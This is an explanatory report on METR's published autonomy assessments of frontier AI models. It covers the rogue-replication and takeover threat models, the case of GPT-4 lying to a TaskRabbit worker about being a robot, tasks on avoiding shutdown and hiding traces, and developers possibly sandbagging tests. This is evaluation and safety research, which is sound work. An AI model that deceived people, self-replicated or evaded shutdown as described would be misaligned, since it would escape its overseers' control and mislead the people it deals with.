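# METR's published autonomy assessments of frontier AI models, 2024 to 2025

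## What METR tests and why

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do on a computer without a person directing them. Between August 2024 and November 2025 it published twelve reports on particular models, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4o and ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Each is an autonomy assessment, which covers how well a model acts on its own over many steps and what that ability implies for severe risk.

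On one reading of the series, METR first found that the models could not do enough to be dangerous, and later found that they could do much more, but not enough to cause a catastrophe as long as certain assumptions held. Whether this reading is right depends on what METR measured and what it inferred from the measurements.

Beth Barnes started METR in 2022 as ARC Evals, the evaluation arm of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which the researcher Paul Christiano ran. She had worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In August 2023 ARC Evals said its purpose was to provide "early warnings of models with dangerous capabilities". According to METR's *Updates*, the group announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it took its present name on 4 December 2023. Donations fund METR, which accepts no funding from AI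 companies but uses the model access and free usage they provide.

METR expects AI systems eventually to do most of what people can do, and it thinks humanity could lose control of systems that are more capable than people and have conflicting goals. It argues for early warning because events might then move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious. On this view, a test is useful only if it detects the danger some time before it arrives.

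### What it means to test a model for autonomy

Most tests of language models consist of short, self-contained problems, such as multiple-choice questions or programming puzzles. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), METR's first public report on its method, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested agents instead, arguing that short problems give limited information about dangerous abilities because risk depends on how a system behaves in a real environment.

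An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program called the scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the goal and the available kinds of action. The model may write out some reasoning before it writes its next action, such as an operating system command. The scaffold executes the command on a virtual machine, adds the command and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop continues until the agent returns an answer or is clearly stuck.

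The same model can be used in very different agents. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from three models and three scaffolds. Their simplest scaffold let the model run commands and record its reasoning. A more elaborate one also let it browse the web and delegate subtasks to new copies of itself. Any score therefore measures a model together with a particular scaffold, and a better scaffold may produce a more capable agent from the same model. Elicitation is work on scaffolds, prompts or training that aims to bring out a model's best performance.

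The researchers tried to measure the models' ability to act autonomously separately from their willingness to do so. The developers had trained both GPT-4 and Claude to refuse unethical requests, so the agents often declined parts of a task. When that happened, a human overseer replaced the refusal with agreement, such as a promise to make a plan, and let the model continue. One long run needed ten such corrections, about 6% of the agent's actions. The simplest agent's standing instructions also gave its ultimate goal as "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". Under these conditions, a low score is hard to attribute to unwillingness.

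A list of completed and failed tasks doesn't show how hard the tasks were. In 2023 the researchers graded difficulty by their own judgement. In 2024 METR added human baselines, which are timed attempts at a task by a skilled person, so that it can express the task's difficulty in working time.

### Rogue replication and AI research automation

METR designs its tests to give warning of two dangers. Rogue replication means that an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it runs on, independently of people and despite attempts to shut it down. METR used the phrase in the title of a 2024 post, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*; a threat model is an account of how a particular harm would come about. Earlier reports use the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, and Kinniment and colleagues broke that down into four things that a system would have to do by itself:

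1. Make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime.
2. Turn the money, or other resources, into more computing power.
3. Install its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its scaffold on new machines, and improve itself.
4. Notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The first three steps can reinforce one another, since each new copy can earn money and rent more machines. The fourth step would keep the process going when a payment fails or a hosting company closes an account.

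The list of four omits evading shutdown, although ARC tested for it from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names avoiding shutdown alongside replication and acquiring resources in its description of ARC's work on that model. One task required the model to hide its traces on the server where it was running.

The 2023 definition also does not require a system to be able to steal its own weights or break out of its developer's control. Kinniment and colleagues excluded these abilities on purpose, because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody else had leaked or stolen the weights. In that case the model would not need to escape, and the open question would be whether it could survive and spread afterwards.

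They care about this threshold as much for its effect on testing as for the harm itself. While a system runs only where people put it, testers can try to assess what it can do. Once it can multiply outside human control, they would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over years of running time. The copies could retrain themselves, build better scaffolds, and possibly train more advanced successors. At that scale, even crude methods such as ransomware, blackmail or paying people to commit crimes could do serious damage. A few runs of one agent on a virtual machine are poor evidence of what so many copies could do.

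The other danger is AI research automation, in which AI systems drastically speed up AI research. METR's threshold in 2025 was a speedup of more than tenfold. METR's *Featured Research* describes its evaluations as focused on broad autonomous capabilities and the ability to accelerate AI research and development. This ability matters for early warning because if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a much stronger model could soon follow an assessment and make it out of date.

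The two dangers, self-replication and research automation, require overlapping skills. An agent that can set up a server, diagnose a failed installation and retrain a small model has some of the skills needed for both. But replication also requires dealing with banks, hosting companies and strangers, and research automation requires more skill in machine learning than replication does. Good results on software tasks are therefore only indirect evidence about either danger.

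METR's more recent work also considers the threat from AI agents inside the companies that develop them. *Progress Report March - June 2026* summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. These agents already have access to computing power, so the first two steps of the 2023 list matter less for them.

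### The 2023 assessment of GPT-4 and Claude

METR's own list, *Evaluation reports*, starts with an entry dated 17 March 2023 on GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI had given ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. The researchers then investigated whether such a program, given a cloud server, a small amount of money and an account for using a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to dislodge. The model had to carry out a phishing attack on a particular person, install an open-source language model on a new server, make sensible high-level plans, hide its traces, and get people to do simple jobs through hiring sites like TaskRabbit.

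In the best-known part of the exercise, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), drawing on ARC's fuller account, adds that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring a worker. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie to suit a conversation, but weak evidence that it could have devised the plan.

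The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that preliminary assessments found GPT-4 "ineffective at autonomously replicating, acquiring resources, and avoiding being shut down 'in the wild.'" These assessments involved no fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose) for the task. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI put the conclusion more cautiously, as "probably not yet capable". ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI accepted that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the released version and do its own fine-tuning.

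Kinniment and colleagues partly filled the gap by testing four agents on twelve tasks. Two agents ran on the released GPT-4, one on an early version of GPT-4 and one on Claude v1.3. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a full phishing attack or adapting an open model to handle longer texts. The agents completed the task in nine of the 48 runs and partly completed it in three. All four found the password. At least one agent placed a phone call through an online service, at least one listed the most-read BBC articles, and at least one looked up an election result on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. The best agent, which combined the released GPT-4 with the scaffold for delegating, completed four tasks, and the Claude agent completed two.

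The failures are more informative than the totals. In the phishing task, for which a real student had agreed to play the victim, the GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, wrote a fluent email based on that research, and built an unconvincing fake login page. It then tried to sign up with web hosts under a made-up address and got stuck repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a page. The Claude agent was asked to ensure that its own scaffold would always restart after a crash. It guessed the scaffold's location incorrectly and issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the real program had been on that machine.

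The researchers had picked tasks that they believed were easier than replication, so they expected a system able to replicate under messy real conditions to solve most or all of the twelve. The agents solved only the easiest, and the researchers concluded that the agents were "far from capable of ARA". However, passing all twelve tasks would not have shown that an agent could replicate. The argument also depends on the researchers having judged the relative difficulty correctly, although there was plenty of room for error because eight of the twelve tasks were beyond every agent.

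Kinniment and colleagues were much less certain how far the finding extends beyond those four agents. Many runs failed because the agents repeated themselves or invented facts, weaknesses that a different prompt or a little more training might reduce. The released GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than the early version, although nobody had trained it for replication. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that casual users without access to fine-tuning could come close to the threshold with these models. They would not say the same about the next generation, meaning models with roughly a hundred times the effective computing power, unless somebody tested those models during training.

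### The twelve reports

The table lists the twelve reports in order of publication. Its last column follows the labels in METR's list, which marks each report as either a partnership or having no company involvement. The two Claude 3.5 Sonnet entries are for different models that Anthropic released under the same name in June and October 2024.

| Date | Models | Developer | Did the developer take part? |
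|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | Yes |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | Yes |
| 30 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | Anthropic | Yes |
| 31 January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) and o1 | Anthropic; OpenAI | Yes |
| 12 February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | No |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Yes |
| 5 March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No |
| 4 April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Yes |
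| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | Yes |
| 27 June 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen models | DeepSeek; Alibaba | No |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Yes |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | Yes |

METR tested more models than appear in this list of published reports. In 2025 it also tested Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4, among others, without giving them separate entries. The three reports without company involvement all concern Chinese developers. Seven of the other nine cover at least one OpenAI model, so the series follows OpenAI's releases more closely than any other developer's.

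METR's ambitions for the reports grew during these fifteen months. It describes the evaluations partly as a way to pilot arrangements for outsiders to test a company's models, which fits the earlier reports well enough. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) goes further, calling the GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward in assessing whether a new model or near-future models pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) sets the aim of assessing that risk across the whole industry.

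## The 2024 tests: agents compared with people on a time limit

METR's assessment of GPT-4o, published in August 2024, used 77 tasks, up from twelve in the 2023 study. METR also compared the agent's score with the scores of people working under a time limit. GPT-4o performed about as well as people given 30 minutes per task. By January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o1 was performing about as well as people given two hours.

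### How METR scored GPT-4o

The 77 tasks belonged to 30 families of similar tasks. OpenAI described them in its GPT-4o system card, its report on the model's safety testing. As quoted in the forum post *gpt 4o system card*, OpenAI said the tasks covered software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use. It called them prerequisites for dangers such as self-proliferation and faster machine learning research. As in 2023, passing them would not show that an agent could replicate itself.

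One task family, env_scientist, requires the agent to work out the hidden rules of a complex environment by observing it and experimenting. Another, avoid_shutdown, is named after an ability that ARC had already tested for in GPT-4. METR also used other people's tasks. The talk *METR Updates & Research Directions* describes importing them, timing humans on them, and then scaling and weighting the results.

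METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) sets out the requirements for a task and describes most of the method as very similar across the reports. A program must be able to score the task objectively, and the task must be impossible to answer in a single response, so that the agent has to use the command line and revise its work. These rules make it practical to run many tasks many times, but they favour work with a clear end and a checkable answer.

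The GPT-4o agent attempted each task ten times, and each attempt earned a score between 0 and 1. Repetition matters because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The average score for a task doesn't show this variation, since 0.7 could mean seven complete successes and three complete failures, or ten attempts that each earned partial credit.

METR then combined the 77 task scores into one number, weighting each task by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. The whole family therefore has a weight of √*n*, so a family of four tasks counts as much as two single-task families. This is a compromise between a plain average, which would let a family with many similar tasks dominate the result, and equal weights for every family, which would discard most of the information in the larger families.

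A second adjustment made six bands of difficulty count equally, so each band supplied a sixth of the overall score. As a hypothetical example, suppose one band holds a family of four tasks and two single tasks, and that before the adjustment the family has a total weight of 2 and each single task a weight of 1. Each single task then supplies a quarter of the band's score, or about 4.2% of the overall score, and each task in the family supplies an eighth, or about 2.1%. If another band held only two single tasks, each would supply about 8.3% of the overall score.

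The overall score therefore differs from the share of tasks that the agent completed. An agent that solved every task in the two easiest bands and nothing else would score one third, whether those bands held ten tasks or fifty. The adjustment prevents a large number of easy tasks from inflating the score, but when a band has few tasks, each one heavily affects the result.

### Where the 30 minutes came from

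A weighted score such as 0.4 is hard to interpret by itself, so METR compared the agents with people given different time limits on the tasks. With a short limit, people can finish only the quick tasks, and their score rises as the limit grows. The main result of the comparison is the time limit at which the human score is closest to the agent's. For GPT-4o, that limit was 30 minutes.

The 30-minute figure describes how much the people could finish in that time. It does not mean that the agent worked for 30 minutes, or that GPT-4o could do any task that takes a person half an hour.

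METR attached wide error bars to the estimate, mainly because it had at most two human baselines for any task. If one person needs 20 minutes for a task and another needs 90, a single baseline could make the task look either feasible or infeasible within a 30-minute limit, depending on who provided it. Using more tasks helps average out these differences, but the weighting counteracts this where a band contains few tasks.

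The contractors who supplied the baselines were also not always experts in the task's field, and someone new to a field may spend much of the time learning what a specialist already knows. Slow baselines make the human score at any given time limit too low, which overstates how long people need to match the agent. GPT-4o's equivalent might well have been shorter than 30 minutes if the baselines had come from specialists. Collecting more baselines from the same kind of contractor would narrow the error bars but not remove this bias.

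Comparisons between models avoid part of the difficulty, since every model faces the same tasks and human times affect the comparison only through the difficulty bands. METR's report, quoted in the discussion under *gpt 4o system card*, places GPT-4o above Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4-Turbo and slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) would therefore fall a little above the 30-minute mark on the same scale. METR was already using that model as the standard for judging newer ones before it published a separate report on it.

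### o1-preview and o1-mini

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, both trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On METR's tasks, o1-preview initially scored below the public models when run with the simple scaffold. OpenAI (2024) reported that in basic scaffolds both models seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to feedback from the environment.

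The weakness was specific to acting over many steps. o1-preview and o1-mini seemed better than public models at writing code in one go, making sensible plans, and advising or correcting others. METR built a scaffold around those strengths, in which the two models advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The adapted agents performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) in METR's baseline scaffold.

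The new models had a scaffold made for them and Claude did not, so the comparison was uneven. This probably gave them only a modest advantage, because the changes had smaller and mixed effects when METR applied them to other models. A bigger difficulty is that when one model in an agent advises another, the results do not measure the adviser alone. Some of the skill in using tools may have come from the model taking the advice.

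METR said the two models did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The score had risen substantially within a few days of access, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so the score was more reliable as a lower bound on the models' capabilities than as an upper bound.

### o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new)

The full o1 showed the same pattern at a higher level of performance. METR tested a checkpoint, a version saved during development before the one OpenAI released. In the simple scaffold, this checkpoint also seemed to do worse than a public model. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, in part by having the agent choose among six options at each step. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that the agent then performed similarly to people with a two-hour limit on each task attempt.

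That put o1 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI identified as the best public model in the baseline scaffold. OpenAI did not specify whether METR had used the old or the new model of that name, so it is unclear whether this result ranks o1 above Anthropic's October model.

The agent also completed an env_scientist task that METR had seen no public model complete. One success barely changes an overall score, but it shows an ability that the average could easily hide. An agent can reason better than its rivals but handle tools worse, and its overall score will mostly reflect whichever weakness causes more failed attempts.

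According to secondary accounts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) performed close to the level of people given one hour. METR covered the model in the same report as o1. The evidence for the one-hour figure is weaker than for o1's two hours, a figure OpenAI published in its summary of METR's work before the report appeared.

The human time limit that the agents matched rose fourfold in five months, from 30 minutes for GPT-4o to two hours for o1, but part of this apparent progress came from METR's engineering. The GPT-4o result came from a simple agent and the o1 result from a tailored one, and in the simple scaffold o1 did worse than a public model. The fourfold increase is also in time limits, not scores. If few tasks in the suite take people between 30 minutes and two hours, a small rise in score could move an agent from the lower limit to the higher one.

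### What a time limit can and cannot express

The comparison gave readers a scale they could understand. It also let METR track progress on tasks of very different lengths, whereas the 2023 study could only show that agents had solved the easiest tasks and failed the rest. This was useful for early warning, because a score that rises from one model to the next is informative well before any model can replicate itself.

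People and an agent can still have very different abilities when their scores are equal. For example, people who completed every task in the three easiest bands within a certain time limit, and none in the three hardest, would score 50%. An agent that scored 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 30% and 10% across the six bands would also average 50%. The people are dependable on short tasks but don't have time for long ones. The agent fails a fifth of the tasks in the easiest band, but it sometimes finishes work that the people could not have completed within the limit.

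Because of these differences, an agent could be more or less dangerous than its average score implies. Replication requires a long chain of steps, so an agent that often fails at simple ones may never complete it, even if its average equals that of a competent person. But an agent that occasionally succeeds at something hard can be run many times, unlike a person with a two-hour limit.

The time limit also applies to each task separately. Doing many unrelated exercises, with two hours for each, differs from working on a two-month project, which requires a person to remember earlier decisions and notice when the plan has stopped making sense. If an agent matches people on the exercises, that is weak evidence that it would match them on the project.

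The 2024 tests used an unusual comparison, estimating how much time people would need to equal an agent's overall score. For forecasting, it is more useful to know how long a task can be before the agent starts to fail, and METR turned to that question in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it completes with 50% reliability, where length is the time human professionals take to do them.

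<!-- Editor's note: S4 (METR's GPT-4o report) is not used, because the tool had refused the same report as "not to be used" under several addresses. The GPT-4o scoring facts come from the section brief and S8. Human times for individual tasks are therefore missing and the section is short of its length. The one-hour figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) comes from the brief and is unchecked against METR's own pages. -->

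## How much a better agent could add

A success is good evidence that a model can do a task, provided that the agent didn't guess or cheat, but a failure is harder to interpret. The task may be beyond the model, or the model may have an ability that a different prompt, scaffold or more training would bring out. A low score therefore shows a lack of ability only if the agent performed close to the best the model could do.

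METR (2024) argues in its elicitation guidelines that a test should measure what a model could do after some improvement, not only what it does as delivered. Someone who steals the weights or works for the developer could fine-tune the model. If the developer releases it widely, many users will experiment with prompts and tools, and some may find a combination that the testers missed. A developer could also adjust a model so that it fails a test's particular tasks while keeping most of the relevant abilities. This is harder if the testers actively try to raise the score.

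Testers cannot try every improvement to an agent themselves. In a report on the effects of further elicitation, published the same day as the guidelines, METR (2024) explains that its example protocol adds a safety margin for dangerous abilities that later improvements might unlock. To judge how large that margin should be, testers need to know roughly how many of an agent's failures someone else could fix.

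### Sorting failures by how easy they are to fix

METR's guidelines divide failures into three kinds and recommend a different treatment for each. Testers can improve the agent on a set of practice tasks and have a separate set for the final test.

| Kind of failure | What it means | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small, general fix would remove it on almost any task | The agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left | Fix it even during the final test, or count the run as a success |
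| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then let any remaining failures stand |
| Trade-off | A fix for this task might do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and let the rest stand |

A spurious failure should be something an attentive person without expertise in the subject could notice and correct. The error should also go in the same direction each time. If a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, one added instruction may correct it. But if it sometimes overestimates their difficulty and sometimes underestimates it, the problem is probably poor judgement, which an instruction won't fix.

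When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

For the GPT-4o assessment, trained annotators reviewed 152 of the agent's failed runs and picked out the most important mistake in each, and METR then sorted the mistakes into these categories. It judged 68 of them (45%) to be real limitations of the model and 78 (51%) to be spurious. The other six (4%) seemed fixable with trade-offs.

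METR also sorted the mistakes by type. Bad reasoning was the most common, with 43 cases, followed by flawed plans with 25. In 18 runs the agent submitted an answer long before it had enough information or had used up its budget. Faulty code accounted for 15 cases and misread results for 12. The remaining quarter fell into a dozen rarer types.

Some of the failures look well within the model's ability to avoid. On one of the easiest tasks, the agent had to find the word that produces a given hash, a code that is easy to compute from a word but hard to reverse. It wrote a sensible program to try combinations of letters, but gave up after a single attempt and submitted the word "fence", which nothing in its work had suggested.

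METR's headline comparison, which put GPT-4o level with people given 30 minutes per task, came from a simple agent with these spurious failures left in. If half of an agent's failures are spurious, meaning easy to fix, its score could greatly understate what the model can do. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts. At the rate METR found, about 31 of the 60 failures would be spurious, and turning all of them into successes would raise the total to 71.

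That calculation is too generous, because the annotators recorded one mistake per run, and an agent that gets past it may make another later. If METR classified the mistakes correctly, 78 is closer to the maximum number of those 152 runs that easy fixes could turn into successes.

### Repairing ten runs

METR then tried repairing some failures. It chose ten failed runs, spread over five tasks, in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. The researchers returned the environment to the point of the error, had the model generate several possible next actions, and continued the run with the first one that avoided the error. They repeated this whenever the agent made another unsupported jump. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

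METR had picked an error it thought would be among the easiest to fix, and tasks on which it already expected spurious failures. The success rate of four in ten on these runs is therefore weak evidence of the rate for all 78 spurious failures, and even weaker evidence of the rate for all 152. Even if the ten runs had been independent and randomly sampled, the 95% confidence interval would be about 12% to 74%. The runs were also not fully independent, since they came from only five tasks.

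It is also hard to attribute the four successes to the repair, because results vary between attempts and some of the runs might have succeeded after any fresh start from the same point. To separate the two effects, METR would need to rewind a comparison group of runs and continue them without screening out the error. The researchers also chose the replacement actions by hand, and a person who can recognise an unsupported conclusion may steer the agent in ways that an automatic check would not.

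METR had some evidence that a program could do the screening. METR showed GPT-4-Turbo, a weaker model, 20 cases in which the agent's last action didn't follow from its reasoning, and GPT-4-Turbo identified the problem every time. A usable check would also have to leave sound actions alone, which these 20 cases didn't test.

Three of the six runs that still failed ended with the agent repeating the same or nearly the same action until its budget ran out. METR's guidelines list repetitive behaviour among the spurious failures. A scaffold that fixed both faults might therefore have rescued more than four runs.

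The experiment does show that GPT-4o was able to do some of the tasks it failed. It might therefore achieve more in a better agent, but the experiment doesn't establish how much more. If the four-in-ten rate held for all spurious failures, the agent in the example above would go from 40 successes to about 52, a gain of about 12 compared with 31 in the generous calculation. METR knew of no change it could make within a few hours that would substantially improve the agent.

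### Tuning the agent for o1, DeepSeek-R1 and o3

With o1, the same problem was large enough to change the ranking of the models. o1 scored below a public model in the simple scaffold, but it matched people given two hours per task in a modified one. By recovering some of the missing performance, METR reduced how much it might still be underestimating o1. The result also made low scores from simple scaffolds less trustworthy for similar models.

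METR first developed the Triframe scaffold for o1-preview and later came to see it as suited to reasoning models in general, according to its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, published in March 2025, describes a version of Triframe. At each step the model writes a plan and then proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it, so that a poor plan doesn't affect every option. The model rates each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold executes the command with the highest average. Choosing commands this way helps if the model is better at recognising a good command than at writing one on the first try.

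R1 had no built-in format for calling tools at the time, so METR told it to write commands in marked blocks of code, and the scaffold executed only the first block in each response. METR also removed R1's earlier reasoning from the record the model received at the next step, because that reasoning was long and repetitive. These changes improved the agent's results on practice tasks separate from the final test.

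METR noticeably improved its agent in less than a week of tuning, which suggests that another week might have improved it further. In its *Autonomy evals guide*, METR had hoped that a small, experienced team could carry out the recommended elicitation within a month. It described its effort on R1 as moderate and acknowledged that nobody can prove that an elicitation method cannot be improved.

R1's remaining faults are another reason to think it could do better. It sometimes made up the result of a command that had never run, and sometimes it returned no command or several at once. METR thought that basic training for work as an agent might significantly increase R1's abilities. The 2024 guidelines call for such training before a test, but METR's reported work on R1 was on the scaffold. Because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, anybody with enough skill and computing power could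 do the training that METR had not done. METR's results could therefore still be a large underestimate of what R1 can do.

It was unclear how much of R1's weak performance was due to elicitation. R1 scored only slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3, the same company's model without extended reasoning, although it beat V3 by far more on several programming benchmarks. METR found this contrast striking. A poorly fitting scaffold could explain it, but R1's lead over V3 was also modest on some other benchmarks, including one made up of real software repairs.

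METR did less elicitation for o3 in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it "only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds" in a relatively short time. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. Given the experience with o1, the o3 result is best read as a lower bound on what the model could do.

Some models do better with a simple scaffold, though. In METR's preliminary measurements of later models, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, a basic agent loop. METR has to try more than one scaffold to find the better one for a new model, and it had little time to do that with o3.

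### The checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

By November 2025, METR was testing directly for ways it might have underestimated a model. Its main estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR then tested whether a larger budget, a fairer set of tasks or a different scaffold would raise the estimate.

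An agent's budget consists largely of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. METR had limited R1 to 8 million tokens per attempt, and it gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million, more than it had given any earlier model. OpenAI's interface could not return several candidate actions from one request, so the scaffold spent more tokens on each step, and the larger budget did not allow four times as much work.

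To find out whether a higher token limit would help the agent, METR calculated what the time horizon would have been at each smaller budget, counting every unfinished run as a failure. The gains were modest beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, so an agent of the same design was unlikely to do much better by running longer. This narrows the possible underestimate of the time horizon.

The result applies only to that design. In its R1 report, METR mentioned recent work in which simple strategies that used a great deal of model output produced surprisingly strong results. An agent might, for instance, use its tokens to make many separate attempts and keep the best, instead of continuing one long attempt.

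Faults in the tasks mattered more. METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found that some tasks were ambiguous or required something the agent did not have. Removing seven such tasks raised the estimate by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's estimate rose by the same proportion, so the faults had not distorted the comparison between the two models. METR warned that this method pushes the estimate upwards, because it looked for faults only in failed runs.

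METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than with METR's usual scaffold. Its estimated time horizon with Codex was less than an hour. It also did worse with a simple scaffold that used automatic compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long run to free up space. For technical reasons, METR could not run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks, but a small difference in tasks is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for Codex.

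METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different way of working, and its 2026 follow-up supports that explanation. GPT-5 running in Codex often ended with an offer to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. People normally use Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, interactively and check the work as it goes along, but METR's tasks allow no such help.

The follow-up also makes the very low Codex figure look less typical. For GPT-5, the difference between Codex and Triframe was not statistically significant. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of bootstrap samples, which are recalculations on randomly redrawn data. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them. When METR raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, the estimate barely changed.

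*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical forum post from 2026, attributes much of the recent progress in real use to Codex and Claude Code and calls METR's scaffold "almost certainly worse". The measurements count against that claim for METR's own tasks, where the agent works alone, but they don't settle whether the commercial scaffolds add more when a person is there to answer questions and correct mistakes. METR also described its adaptations of the two products as rough, and thought small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could bring moderate gains.

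These comparisons make it less likely that METR missed a large improvement already available in a well-known product, but they cannot rule out a better method that only the developer knows about. On that point, METR relied on OpenAI's statement that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify the statement.

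## The time horizon: one number for each model

In early 2025 METR replaced the human time limit with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR's February 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3 used the new measure, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) set out the full method a month later.

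Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page which the group updates with new measurements. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

### How METR calculates a horizon

The method needs tasks of very different lengths. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three suites. HCAST, METR's collection of software, security, machine learning and reasoning tasks, supplied 97, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research tasks, each rated at eight hours. The third suite has 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, which METR wrote to also measure models from before 2023.

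| Human time | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor |

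Most of the human times come from contractors with an average of about five years' experience in their field. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks with no successful timed attempt, including 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length.

METR counts every attempt by an agent as either a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, it sets a pass mark that reflects human performance, and an agent that gets most of the way to that mark receives no credit. METR also counts an attempt as a failure if the agent succeeded by cheating.

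METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, so the step from 5 to 10 minutes is as large as the step from 5 to 10 hours. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the probability of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A program fits both values to the agent's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family, as METR did in 2024.

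The formula implies that the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal (h/t)ᵝ. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

### What the curve implies for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published two points on the curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The 50% horizon is 5.4 times the 80% horizon, and the odds of success are 4 times as high at the 80% horizon, so 5.4ᵝ = 4 and the slope β is about 0.82. Each time a task doubles in length, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8.

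The formula also gives success rates for task lengths at which METR published no figure. The agent should complete about 69% of one-hour tasks, about 29% of 8-hour tasks, which are about three times as long as the 50% horizon, and about 16% of 20-hour tasks.

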